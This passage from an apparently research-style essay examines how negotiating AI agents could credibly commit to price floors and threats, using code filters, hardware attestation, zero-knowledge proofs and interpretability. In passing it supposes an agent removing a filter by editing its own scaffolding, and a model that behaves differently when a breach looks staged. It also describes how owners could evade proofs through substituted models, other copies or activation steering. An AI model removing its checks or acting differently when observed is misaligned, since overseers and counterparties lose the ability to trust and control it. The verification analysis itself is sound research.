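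Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, calculated how much such limits help when an agent is unreliable. In their model, an inventor's agent and an investor's agent bargain over an invention worth between 0 and 1. In one example, the investor's agent should pay 60 per cent of the value but makes random errors. The inventor's agent rejects payments that are too low, and a budget cap cuts off those that are too high. The investor gains on average until the size of the errors reaches 0.4 without the cap, or 0.6 with it. The calculation assumes, perhaps optimistically, that errors don't get worse for more complex inventions.

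A budget is an especially simple commitment because an agent can't spend money it doesn't have. Stephenson and colleagues note that a buyer with a tight budget might get a better price from sellers with poor outside options but lose deals with the other sellers. They doubt this would work in their setting, because sellers could respond by disclosing less of the invention.

Code can also check more complicated rules. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, put a checking layer between two agents that were dividing two goods. The layer returned rule-breaking messages to the sender instead of delivering them. They tested two Llama models, with 30 negotiations per condition. For the smaller model, the checks reduced the standard deviation of efficiency (the share of the best possible joint value that the agents achieved) from 0.152 to 0.083. For the larger model,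 it fell from 0.066 to 0.058, which could easily be chance. Average efficiency hardly changed for either model. The checks may prevent some bad outcomes, but there is little sign that they help the agents find better deals. Each returned message makes the model generate another, so a layer like this needs a limit on the number of attempts.

### What the code leaves to the model

The filter blocks acceptances below 600, but the model still writes the messages. It might write, "I'd happily take 590, but the system won't let me." The buyer then knows that an offer of 600 will succeed, so the seller loses its chance at the other 300 even though the filter enforced the floor.

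The model can also concede through side terms, such as free delivery, that a price check ignores. A profit check works better than a price check if it includes every cost. In a commercial version of Zhang and colleagues' test, which added fulfilment costs and overheads for merchants, GPT-4o-mini's rate of loss-making deals was 32.6 per cent. Suppose a merchant buys 10 units that it can resell for 100 each, with fulfilment costs of 10 per unit and a fixed overhead of 100. A check that omits the overhead allows prices up to 90 per unit, but the merchant loses money above 80.

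The software's record of a deal does not always match what the agents agreed. Albayaydh and Zhao read three free-text negotiations that their software had recorded as failures and found clear agreements in two. In one, an agent had left out the word "ACCEPT". In the other, an agent had put it on the same line as the terms instead of on a separate line.

The owner can also remove the code. *Renegotiable Options* shows how much this can matter, using Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol as buyers and sellers. A seller could spend 8 to adapt a product for one buyer, which raised its value to that buyer from 10 to 22. The buyer held an option to purchase it for 15. In one version, the buyer had to use the option or go without, and the seller adapted the product in all 288 games. In another, the buyer could let the option lapse and offer its own price, and no seller adapted the product. The sellers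 had good reason not to, because when buyers were asked separately what they would pay for an adapted product, they offered at most 1. Human sellers in an earlier experiment were more trusting and adapted the product in 67 per cent of pairs when the buyer could let the option lapse.

The weaker contract is like a filter that the owner can switch off once the buyer has walked away from 590. A buyer who expects this will wait, so the filter gains the seller nothing.

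Commitments in the weights may be no more durable than commitments in the surrounding code, because an owner who can delete a line of code can usually load a different model as well. Putting the commitment in the weights helps if the owner has no equally good model without it and can't cheaply train one. It also helps if the agent can edit its own scaffolding, since it could then remove a filter. A predicate of the weights can also cover what the model writes as well as what it accepts, but this makes it much harder to prove.

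Simple code seems a better place than the model for a commitment to a single price or a clear trigger. If the commitment has to cover free conversation, the owner must either prove something about the model's weights or remove the conversation. Either way, the other side needs evidence that the owner is running the system covered by the proof.

### Whether the proved program is the one running

Clifton suggested that an AI system could let its counterpart inspect a copy of itself. The inspection establishes facts only about the copy, and the owner might hand over a seller with the filter but run one without it. If the owner publishes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the program's files, the buyer can check that it matches the proved program, but still has only the owner's word that this program is running.

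The buyer has to trust both a checking mechanism and the setting that gives its result meaning. The mechanism includes the proof checker, the hash and any hardware that reports what is running. Experts can examine and attack these before anyone relies on them. The setting includes facts such as whether the owner can sell the item by telephone, and buyers usually learn these from contracts, institutions and experience with the owner. In an example from Stephenson and colleagues, the mechanism works but the buyer is still misled. A seller proves that something can lift 10,000 pounds on little fuel, and the buyer, who expected a forklift, receives an elephant.

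The most practical mechanism for now is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that can report which program it has loaded. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used one to prove that an agent's replies had passed through a public safety filter. Applied to the seller, their method would work as follows:

1. The protected area loads the public filter program and computes its hash.
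2. The owner loads the private agent, including its prompt, inside the filter program, which controls all its inputs, outputs and tool calls.
3. For each reply, the hardware signs a document containing the program's hash and a hash of the buyer's message and the reply.
4. The buyer checks the signature against the hardware provider's public key and compares both hashes with its own calculations.

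The buyer learns that this filter processed this reply, but sees none of the seller's private prompt. In simulated attacks, Jin and colleagues changed the filter's code 10 times, the signed document 100 times and the reply 100 times, and the checks detected every change. The protected set-up took about 34 per cent longer than an ordinary one, and its server cost $0.19 per hour, about 18 times as much.

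This method suits a price filter better than the filters that Jin and colleagues tested. Their content filter was itself a language model and missed 46 per cent of unsafe cases, which is one reason they warn against calling the result a proof of safety. A price filter only compares two numbers, so it has no such error rate. But the method doesn't prove anything about the model's weights. The agent in the experiment called GPT-5.1 through an outside provider, and the signed document covered the call but not the model that answered it. To use a proof about the weights, the owner would have to bring the weights into the measured program or get similar evidence from the provider.

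The private agent must also be unable to tamper with the filter around it. Jin and colleagues recommend loading the agent only as a prompt, with no code that could run inside the protected area. Stephenson and colleagues mention the risk of side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from physical traces such as timing, and recommend extra protection against people with access to the machine. That protection matters here because the owner, who gains most from cheating, may have the machine in its own building. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, a cloud company had the machine, so the buyer had to trust that company instead.

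Another AI agent may not respond appropriately even to a valid check. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, note that a model can learn about its surroundings only from its context. They asked ten models to describe an invention to a possible investor and scored how much each disclosed, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when the prompt described an ordinary environment and 0.45 when it described a protected one. Adding a successful hardware check raised the average only to 0.47, while a failed check lowered it to 0.09. After the successful check, seven models disclosed more and three disclosed less, including GPT-4o, whose disclosure fell by 71 per cent. The checks were simulated and disclosure is an indirect measure of trust, but the results suggest that the buyer's ordinary code should verify the signature and decide how to act on the result. In Jin and colleagues'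 tests, verification took about 5 milliseconds.

### Updates and other instances

A signed document covers one reply and gives no assurance about the next version of the software. Albayaydh and Zhao warn that replacing a model can change how an agent bargains without any visible sign. In their auction test, both Llama models gave the item to the right bidder in all 30 trials. But the winning agent bid its true value in all 30 trials with one model and in only one trial with the other, which someone checking only the winners would have missed.

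For a price floor, a new signature with every reply largely solves the problem, because the buyer can ignore any reply without one. A threat is harder, because B needs to know before a breach what will be running afterwards. One solution is to make B's access to the feed depend on a pass that expires every hour and that only the measured program can renew. If A's owner shuts down or replaces the program after a breach, the feed still stops. But an ordinary power cut would also stop the feed and hurt both sides.

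The owner may also run other agents. While the proved seller refuses 590, a second agent could sell the same item for 560 through another website. A's proved agent could cut B's feed, and another agent with administrator rights could restore it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, distinguish between checking that declared uses of AI chips match their descriptions and checking that there are no undeclared uses. They think states could eventually do both for projects that use thousands of chips for months, but that it will probably remain possible to evade the hardware methods until the technology improves. A negotiating agent can run on far less hardware, so a search for undeclared copies is unlikely to find one.

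Limiting what other copies can do is more realistic. A marketplace could refuse to transfer the item without a signature from a key that exists only inside the measured program. The owner could then run any number of other agents, but none could complete the sale there. The buyer would still have to trust the marketplace to enforce the rule, and rely on a contract or a court to stop the owner from selling the item elsewhere.

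## Whether a reservation value or resolve is a fact about the weights

People often talk as if a model has a fixed walk-away point, much as a metal has a melting point. If it did, a buyer could test the seller agent in one set of negotiations and rely on the result in others. Otherwise, a floor proved for one context region gives little reason to expect a floor anywhere else.

A reservation value in the strict sense is not a fact about the weights alone. The seller's is 600 because a rival buyer has made a firm offer of 600. It would drop if that buyer withdrew, even though the network would be unchanged. The weights might contain an acceptance threshold, or a rule for deriving one from the outside option.

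### From the weights to a threshold

The argument that the weights contain a threshold assumes greedy decoding and a fixed oracle. Let c be any context with a final offer, and let c[x] be the same context with the price changed to x. The weights determine the reply to c[x] for every x, and therefore which prices the agent accepts. If its answer changes just once as x rises, from no to yes, the weights also determine the price where it changes, which is the agent's threshold in c, or r(c). With sampling, the weights determine the probability of acceptance at each price, and r(c) could be the price where this probability reaches one half.

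This is correct wherever a threshold exists (some small models have none), but "the seller's threshold is 600" refers to one number, while r gives a number for every context. Suppose three versions of the seller's prompt all state the same firm offer, and the agent's thresholds in them are 560, 600 and 680. The highest floor the seller can prove for all three is 560. The average threshold is about 613, or 568 if the first version comes up nine times in ten and the others equally often. These are all correct summaries of the same weights, and nothing in the weights makes one of them *the* threshold.

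Perhaps the reservation value a model shows in certain contexts should count as the fact about its weights. The obvious candidate is a plain prompt that assigns no personality, though someone still has to choose what that prompt contains. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, gave Llama-3.3-70B such a prompt in an ultimatum game over 100 tokens, and it began to accept offers at about 30. When they put six worked examples before the question, the threshold ranged from roughly 10 to 40, depending on how many of the examples showed the offer being accepted.

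Another candidate is the mix of contexts the developer trained the model on. But that mix depends on which texts and tasks the developer could get, and a buyer of antiques has no reason to care how the agent behaves on average across them.

One reply is that ordinary dispositions have the same problem. Calling a glass fragile doesn't specify how hard a knock it refers to or whether twisting counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes a proposal by David Manley and Ryan Wasserman that an object is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of the cases when it is struck. The suitable proportion depends partly on the conversation. Critics object that nobody knows how to weigh the cases or compare infinite sets of them. Barbara Vetter argues that no set of triggering conditions is privileged and that we should define fragility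 without any.

We still call glass fragile because it breaks more easily than steel under almost any weighting of the cases. So the objection to a single threshold matters only to the extent that r varies across contexts. If one model had a higher threshold than another in every context, it would be tougher whichever region we chose, and that would be a fact about the two sets of weights. Liang and Xu found bargaining differences between providers that persisted when they changed the prompts, which is a small step towards showing this. But if the first model is tougher with polite buyers and the second with rude ones, we can't rank them without deciding how common rude buyers are.

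### When the test changes the agent

Philosophers have long argued about what it takes to have a disposition, and their examples fit negotiating agents well. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, starts from the simple conditional analysis, which he says nearly everyone once accepted. For the data feed that agent A shares with agent B, the analysis says that A is disposed to cut the feed in response to a resale if and only if A would cut it if B resold the data.

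Lewis credits C. B. Martin with refuting this. Martin imagined a machine, the electro-fink, attached to a dead wire. It detects when a conductor touches the wire and instantly makes the wire live. The wire would therefore conduct if touched, even though it is dead until then. A reversed version of the machine makes a live wire go dead when touched. Schrenk (2010) writes in *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism* that the conditional is neither sufficient nor necessary for the disposition.

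In Lewis's example, a sorcerer is fond of a fragile glass and plans to make it unbreakable the moment anything strikes it, so the glass would not break if struck. But Lewis counts it as fragile, because it is an exact duplicate of other fragile glasses from the same production line, and he holds that exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions.

A's owner could do what the sorcerer does. Suppose A would cut the feed after a resale if its weights were left in place, but the owner watches the log and loads a different model as soon as a resale appears. The owner has time to do this if A writes a long chain of reasoning before it acts, just as the sorcerer has time because breaking isn't instant. Another firm runs the same weights without interfering, and its copy would cut the feed. On Lewis's view A is therefore disposed to retaliate, even though B can resell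 the data and keep the feed.

A test can also create the disposition being tested for. Suppose the seller agent has no settled limit, and a researcher asks for the lowest price it would take. It writes "620". That answer is now part of its context, so it may refuse 610, which it would have accepted if nobody had asked. The weights don't change, so this is a case like Martin's only if the disposition belongs to the weights together with the conversation so far.

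Lewis's revised analysis is roughly that a thing is disposed to respond to a stimulus if it has some intrinsic property that, together with the stimulus, would cause the response if the stimulus arrived and the thing kept the property for long enough. This is close to a predicate of the weights, which describes what the weights would produce from a given input if they stayed fixed. The simple conditional, that the thing would respond if the stimulus arrived, is closer to a predicate of the deployed system. B needs to know whether this conditional is true, even if Lewis is right about the meaning of "disposed".

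### Antidotes

Something can prevent a disposition from showing without removing it. Kroll's *Teleological Dispositions* (2017) recounts Alexander Bird's example of a person who takes poison but survives because they have the antidote, though the poison is still disposed to kill. Handfield's *Unfinkable dispositions* (2008) explains that an antidote leaves the causal basis of the disposition alone and interferes with the process that follows. Similarly, a price filter can block a sale at 590 while leaving the basis of the model's disposition to sell at that price intact.

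Lewis thinks antidotes only require describing the disposition more carefully. A poison is disposed to kill if someone swallows it *without its antidote*, and the seller's model is disposed to accept 590 *when no filter is running*. In *Lewis’ conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, Schlosser counts such cases as a problem that Lewis's repair does not solve. Even if Schlosser is right, the more careful description is good engineering practice, because the owner must then state which software the claim depends on.

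The outcome can also occur without the disposition. In another of Lewis's examples, a man who hates styrofoam tears up any styrofoam dish that he hears someone strike. The dish ends up broken, but we would hesitate to call it fragile. Similarly, if a script cuts B's feed after every resale, whatever A's model writes, the feed is cut even though the model may have no disposition to retaliate.

The interference might also come from inside the weights. Suppose A has learned to cut the feed after a breach, and has separately learned to hold back when the breach looks real rather than staged. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sungho Choi denies that a glass is fragile if its own structure would remove its fragility when struck, but several other philosophers disagree. Lewis's analysis allows a thing to have two opposite dispositions at once. Whichever view is right, a retaliation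 predicate is false of A if its region includes breaches that look real.

### Dispositions that depend on surroundings

Lewis holds that a disposition must rest on something inside the object. His example is Willie, a weakling and a pacifist whose very big brother is strong and willing to fight. Anyone who bothers Willie will regret it, but Lewis attributes the dangerous disposition to the brother. By the same reasoning, if a model that accepts every offer runs behind a price filter, the price floor belongs to the filter rather than to the model.

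Jennifer McKitrick argues that some dispositions depend on an object's surroundings. Her examples include vulnerability, visibility and weight. An older example, from Sydney Shoemaker, is a key's disposition to open his front door, which the key would lose if someone changed the lock. Defenders of Lewis's view can reply that the key is disposed to open locks of a certain type, and that it keeps this disposition after the lock is changed. Seungbae Park rejects McKitrick's definition and examples.

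A reservation value, like the key, depends on its surroundings. It changes when the rival's offer lapses, even if nobody tells the agent. The function r doesn't change when the offer lapses, because the agent's behaviour changes only when the news reaches its context. B's vulnerability to A's threat also depends on B's surroundings, since it falls if B finds another supplier, even though B's own program stays the same.

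Kertzer's account of human resolve, as a product of both a person's traits and the situation, falls between the two views. A small model of the two sensitivities he describes, with invented numbers, shows what this implies. Let a party fight whenever

f × (cost of fighting) < stake + b × (loss of face from backing down),

where f and b are its sensitivities to the two costs. Party X has f = 1 and b = 0.5, and party Y has f = 2 and b = 3. With a stake of 30 and nobody watching, X will bear a cost of up to 30 and Y only up to 15. If an audience makes backing down cost 20 in lost face, X will bear up to 40 and Y up to 45. So X is more resolute in private and Y in public, although neither has changed.

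In this example f and b are traits, while the highest cost a party will bear depends on those traits and the situation. A language model would have resolve in the same sense if its f and b stayed the same across prompts. If changing the system prompt changes f, the comparison with a person's character fails, because the prompt then determines a trait that Kertzer attributes to the person.

### Who or what has the disposition

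Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* proposes how an AI company could make trustworthy offers to its own models. It leaves open whether the other party to such an offer is the weights, one instance with a particular prompt, or a larger system made of many instances. The same question arises for a reservation value, which could belong to the weights alone or to the weights in a particular role. There may also be nothing stable enough to call a reservation value.

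The case for treating the disposition as a fact about the weights is strongest if the disposition is a rule rather than a number. A seller that always refuses less than its stated outside option plus costs has a different threshold for every prompt but follows one policy. If the rule predicted the agent's behaviour in contexts chosen by a sceptic, that would be good evidence that the weights contain it. The leading models that almost always obeyed a limit in their prompt provide some evidence of this kind. Changes in the threshold unrelated to the deal would be evidence against it. For example, the 14 personas tested by Wang, Yao and colleagues changed the smallest acceptable offer in about half of their comparisons.

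A defender could answer that a persona is an instruction to want something different, so a good rule should respond to it. That is reasonable for "you are generous" but less so for "you are a nurse". Any pattern of behaviour is some function of the context, so a defender who may revise the rule after each result can never be proved wrong. The claim can be tested only if someone writes down the rule beforehand.

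We should expect these changes if we instead attribute the disposition to the weights in a role. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, asked Llama-3.1-8B how much of a sum it would give to a stranger who had no say. It gave 49.1 per cent on average when the prompt described it as a generous decision maker, and changing only "generous" to "selfish" lowered this to 22.1 per cent. The pattern was similar with other wordings and sums. When Fan and colleagues' larger Llama played the ultimatum game, an altruistic persona lowered its acceptance threshold from about 30 to about 10.

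Roles also seem to carry over from one task to another. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* sets a model's role with a line such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5, Risk Aversion: 4 out of 5", and compares its choices with those of 78,657 people in ten game roles. Varying three traits (risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust) was enough to match the human choices closely. For people who had played several games, the role that best fitted their choices in the other games also predicted their play in the one left out. The same weights can therefore imitate many people, and each imitation appears fairly consistent. The paper cautions that a good fit doesn't show that the model uses a trait such as "trust" as its name suggests.

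Large differences between prompts that describe the same role would be evidence against attributing the disposition to a role, and there is some evidence of this kind too. Fan and colleagues offered their model either 50 tokens for certain or an even chance of n tokens. With no persona, it began to gamble when n was about 125. Calling it "barely" risk-taking had no effect, but calling it "slightly" risk-taking made it gamble for 20 to 25 tokens, giving up a certain 50 for a gamble worth about 12 on average. Few people would expect "barely" and "slightly" to describe such different characters.

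The same experiment also provides the best argument against any stable disposition. Without a persona, asking the model to reason first moved the switching point to about 140, while showing it worked examples moved it to between 97 and 101. The model is therefore cautious, more cautious or neutral about risk, depending on how the question is laid out. Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which models' generosity varied substantially with the prompt and the structure of the task. Perhaps a model puts together an answer from whatever the wording suggests, and "its risk aversion" is just an average over the experimenter's prompts. If so, choices in one task should help little in predicting choices in another, and changes of wording should push choices in no consistent direction. But a role fitted to some games predicted play in others, which counts against this view.

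On this evidence, a numerical threshold is at best a fact about the weights in a particular role, and even then small changes of wording can move it. A simple rule, such as obeying a limit stated in the prompt, is more plausibly a fact about the weights of the strongest models. Both Llama models date from 2024, so newer models may behave more consistently.

Proving the predicate doesn't require settling whether a reservation value or resolve is a fact about the weights. Once someone has specified the context region, the oracle and the sampling rule, the weights either satisfy the predicate or they don't. The question matters for what to expect outside the region. A buyer who thinks the floor comes from a rule in the weights has reason to expect it to survive an unusual argument that the region leaves out, but a buyer who thinks there is nothing stable does not.

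### Looking for the preference inside the network

When a network processes a context, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations, which change with the context while the weights stay fixed. Several researchers have looked in the activations for something that behaves like a preference.

Fan and colleagues recorded the activations in layer 48 of their model's 80 layers while it played many ultimatum games. They then trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to tell from the activations whether the model would accept. Across their preference tasks the probe was right in 82 per cent of new trials. It works by measuring how far the activations h lie along a particular direction w, so they could also push the model in that direction by replacing h with

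h + λw

while it was choosing (here w has length 1). By adjusting λ they moved the acceptance threshold to targets between 30 and 60. In the lottery they could put the switching point anywhere from about 30 to 200, usually within 2 tokens of the target.

This direction may control the model's reservation value, or it may partly represent the size of the offer. In the data used to find it, accepted offers were labelled "high altruism" and rejected ones "low altruism". The model accepts large offers and rejects small ones, so the labels also correlate with offer size. Pushing along the direction could then make the model treat an offer of 30 as if it were 50, without changing its standard for accepting.

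Zhang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into features that are easier to interpret. They compared the activations under generous and selfish prompts and kept 2,048 features that differed in the same direction across nine pairs of prompts. To test whether these features caused the behaviour, they kept the generous prompt but gave some features the values they had under the selfish one. Replacing the 328 features most associated with multi-step reasoning cut giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points for a random set of the same size.

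They then combined the features into one direction and applied it in other games with no persona in the prompt. In a game where the model could invest money with a stranger, it normally invested 16.4 per cent. Pushing the model towards generosity raised this to 43.2 per cent, and pushing it towards selfishness lowered it to 2.8 per cent. The same direction also shifted the smallest offer the model would accept in the ultimatum game, but barely changed its answers to three arithmetic puzzles. These results are probably the best evidence that at least one bargaining-related preference is more than a reaction to the wording of one task.

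But altruism seems to have affected the threshold differently in the two experiments. An altruistic responder accepted smaller offers in Fan and colleagues' experiment, while in Zhang and colleagues' the push towards generosity appears to have raised the smallest acceptable offer along with everything else. Both results make sense, since a generous responder might take a small share to help the proposer, and a fair-minded one might refuse it as unjust. So even when a feature has a sensible name and reliably controls behaviour, a buyer can't tell from it where the agent will walk away.

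Finding an internal representation would help settle who or what has the disposition, but wouldn't be enough on its own. If researchers found a single mechanism that computed the seller's threshold from its outside option under every persona, wording and opponent they tried, it would be what Lewis calls the causal basis of the disposition, and a good reason to attribute the disposition to the weights. If the mechanism worked differently under each persona, the disposition would belong to the weights in a particular role. If unrelated mechanisms produced the answer in different contexts, there would be little reason to speak of a disposition at all. None of these findings would determine which contexts must be specified to make r a single number. Finding the number 600 in the activations would show even less, because the seller has just read it in the prompt.

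These methods also give the owner a new way to get around a proof. The owner could move the threshold from 600 to 560 by adding a direction to the activations while the agent runs, without changing the weights or the prompt. A floor proved for the weights therefore holds for the deployed system only if the software also does not alter the activations.

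## How much can be proved for present models

The seller's floor predicate now specifies a region C, a probability e and a sampling rule. If the reply is one token sampled at temperature 1 and e is 0.05 per cent, the score of "Reject" must exceed that of "Accept" by about 7.6 whenever the offer is below 600. How an owner could certify this margin depends mainly on the size of the network and on whether C is a list of texts or a continuous range of numbers.

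### Searching for a counterexample

Given enough time, an exact verifier always returns a proof or a counterexample. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that exact verification is possible if the network and the conditions are piecewise linear, meaning that they consist of straight pieces. The standard case is a network of ReLU neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Once we fix which sums are positive, the whole network is a single linear formula, and its largest value over a box of inputs is easy to find. But if 50 neurons have sums that could be positive or not, there are 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵.

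Verifiers skip most of these combinations with branch and bound. They compute a rough bound for the whole region, and if it is too weak to give an answer, they split the region in two and bound each part separately. This continues until there is an answer or time runs out, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*.

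Verifiers often do run out of time, because the problem is hard in general. Vorobyov and Ilyushin credit the 2017 Reluplex paper, by Guy Katz and co-authors, with proving that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Unless P equals NP, which few computer scientists expect, no algorithm is fast on every such network. Limiting prices to between 0 and 1,000 doesn't help, since the problem is just as hard for bounded inputs. A buyer can confirm a violation by running the network once on the bad input, but a floor that holds may have no short proof. NP-completeness describes the worst case, though, so a verifier may still be fast on a particular network, especially a small one.

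Verification is also undecidable for idealised transformers, the kind of network behind language models. If a transformer can read inputs of any length and calculate with unlimited precision, no algorithm can answer every verification question about it. A deployed model has a maximum context length and a fixed number format, so the floor predicate can in principle be decided by running the model on each of its finitely many possible contexts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and contexts of 1,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ of them, so this method is impractical unless C is much smaller.

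### Bounding every output at once

Bound propagation gives up exact answers to save time. CROWN, the basis of many current verifiers, handles a ReLU network roughly like this:

1. Starting from the first layer, it computes the range that each neuron's sum z can take over the region.
2. If that range includes both positive and negative values, it encloses the neuron's output between two straight lines, one never below the true output and one never above it.
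3. It writes the final score difference as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. It then replaces each output with its upper line if the weight is positive and its lower line if the weight is negative, and repeats this layer by layer until only the network's inputs remain.
4. It takes the largest value of the resulting linear formula over the region.

Suppose a toy network reads one number x, the price rescaled to run from −1 to 1, and its score for "Accept" minus its score for "Reject" is

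s = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x) − 0.8.

The output s is −0.8 when x is negative and −x − 0.8 otherwise, so the network always rejects. To bound s, CROWN can replace ReLU(x) with the upper line (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(2x) with the lower line 0. That gives s ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 0.8, which reaches 0.2 at x = 1. The bound is valid but positive, so it doesn't rule out an acceptance, and the verifier returns "unknown". A refinement called α-CROWN can adjust the slope of the lower line, replacing 0 with x/2. The x terms then cancel, leaving s ≤ −0.3, which proves that the network always rejects. If the seller needed a margin of 0.5, this bound would still be too weak, but splitting the region at x = 0 gives the exact maximum of −0.8.

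The slack grows quickly with depth if the bounds are crude. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the calculation across two graphics processors (GPUs) and, in one version, replaced some of CROWN's intermediate ranges with simpler interval arithmetic. That change moved the final bounds by about 4 to 6 in a four-layer network and by more than 700 in a six-layer one. A margin of 7.6 could not be proved with bounds that loose, and language models have dozens of layers. CROWN's own bounds are much tighter, but they also loosen with depth.

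Bound-propagation software handles transformers, but it needs a continuous region of inputs, which suits text poorly. If C is a short list of texts, running the model on each is simpler and gives exact scores.

### Proving a check without showing the weights

All these methods require the weights, which the seller may want to keep secret. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri (2025), in *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, give the example of a citizen who proves that their income is below $30,000 without disclosing the amount. The seller first publishes a commitment, a short string that hides the weights but prevents the seller from swapping them later. It then proves that the committed weights passed a particular check.

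*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, which does this for CROWN. The owner runs CROWN as usual and then proves only that its results are valid, which takes less computation than proving the whole search that produced them. For example, the owner has to show that a straight line stays above a curved function such as tanh over an interval. The gap between them can be smallest only at the ends of the interval or where the curve has the same slope as the line, so checking four points is enough.

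The largest networks on which Zhong and colleagues tested PANDA classify handwritten digits and have 2.9 million parameters. With ReLU neurons, generating a proof took 226 seconds on one processor core, and checking it took about 10 seconds. With tanh neurons, generating a proof took 334 seconds and checking it took 14. CROWN alone needs about half a second. These timings come from simpler versions of the protocols that don't yet hide the weights, though Zhong and colleagues expect full secrecy to add only a small constant factor. Like CROWN, PANDA can answer "unknown", so it can fail to prove a property that holds.

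*FAIRZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) is faster for the size of the network because it proves something weaker. It bounds the difference between two groups' approval rates when a network makes yes-or-no decisions about people, such as loan applicants. It calculates the bound from the network's weights and a few public statistics, such as the difference between the groups' average incomes. The bound depends on how much each layer can stretch its input, so calculating it doesn't require running the network on any applicants. The proof took 343 seconds for a network with 47 million parameters.

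PANDA proves a classifier's local robustness around one known input. FairZK proves a limit on a difference between averages, which a seller could satisfy by treating two groups of buyers identically while selling to both below its floor. Both results apply to networks that take a fixed number of numerical inputs and produce an answer in one pass, not to generated text. These networks don't condition on earlier tokens or sample their outputs, and no oracle is needed to interpret the answer.

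### Proofs of a single reply

Zero-knowledge proofs have reached far larger models when the claim concerns one input. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes provable inference for a DeepSeek model. The largest model so far appears to be Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. Anthropic and its collaborators proved Maverick's inference with a prototype called FlashProve. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve processes about 110 tokens per second on one H100, a data-centre GPU, so a 1,024-token request takes about 9 seconds of GPU time. The proof is 18.78 MB and takes 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16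 million requests.

Proving times have fallen quickly. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Anthropic's figure cited in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). But FlashProve covers only contexts of at most 1,024 tokens, deterministic decoding and a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers. By default, a proof checks only one token, the most likely continuation of the prompt. Anthropic also doesn't promise that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the code all match.

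*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves more about each reply but doesn't hide the weights. Its proof covers every generated token, including random sampling if both sides can see the seed. Proving 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B took 92.5 seconds and cost 6.4 cents. The whole-number version of that model has the same most likely next token as the original only 86.3 per cent of the time. A floor proved for the whole-number version may therefore not hold for the original, so a seller would have to negotiate with the whole-number version. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) claims proofs for models served in the usual way, with random sampling, and reports a proving time of 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. *FlashProve-Next* is a preprint by one independent researcher, and part of its secrecy argument is unproven.

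Maverick is more than 100,000 times the size of PANDA's largest network, but the proof for Maverick establishes much less about behaviour. It shows what the model does in one context, which is not enough to establish a floor predicate, because a floor predicate covers every context.

### What the seller's floor would cost

If C is finite, the owner can close that gap by proving one inference for every context. A rough estimate for the seller needs several assumptions:

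- C is the template from an earlier section, with its 400 prices and 160,000 contexts in all.
- The reply is "Accept" or "Reject", so one forward pass gives its exact probability.
- The seller uses a model like Maverick, and each context takes up FlashProve's full window of 1,024 tokens.
- Proving a margin of 7.6 between two scores costs the same as proving which token is most likely. Both scores are already part of the calculation, so this is plausible.
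- The prover sustains 110 tokens per second, and an H100 costs $3 an hour to rent.

Each context then takes 1,024/110 ≈ 9.3 seconds. The same rate gives the following costs for other regions discussed earlier:

| What the owner proves | Contexts | Time on one H100 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample from C | 6,000 | 16 hours | $47 |
| Whole template | 160,000 | 17 days | $1,240 |
| One message from the grammar, at each of 400 prices | 1.02 billion | 300 years | $7.9 million |
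| Ten earlier offers, each at one of 1,000 prices | 10³⁰ | 3 × 10²³ years | Out of reach |

Proofs for the template are feasible. They would fill about 3 terabytes, and checking them one at a time, using 24 threads for each, would take a month. But a single thread can check a proof in 21 seconds, so checking 24 proofs at once, with one thread for each, could take about 39 hours.

Nearly all of this GPU time is needed only because the weights are secret. FlashProve uses at least 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference, so a buyer with access to the weights could run the whole template in about six GPU-hours. A buyer that trusts attested hardware could have the template run on it without seeing the weights. Sable would be a poor substitute because Solberg warns that it would leak secret weights after about 20,000 proofs, and the template needs eight times that many.

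Longer replies quickly increase the computing time. If the agent could write up to 16 tokens, a BEAVER search might need 15 to 26 forward passes per context, as it did for leaked email addresses, and 17 days would become 9 to 15 months. If the agent reasoned for 1,000 tokens before answering, there would be far too many possible chains of reasoning to cover.

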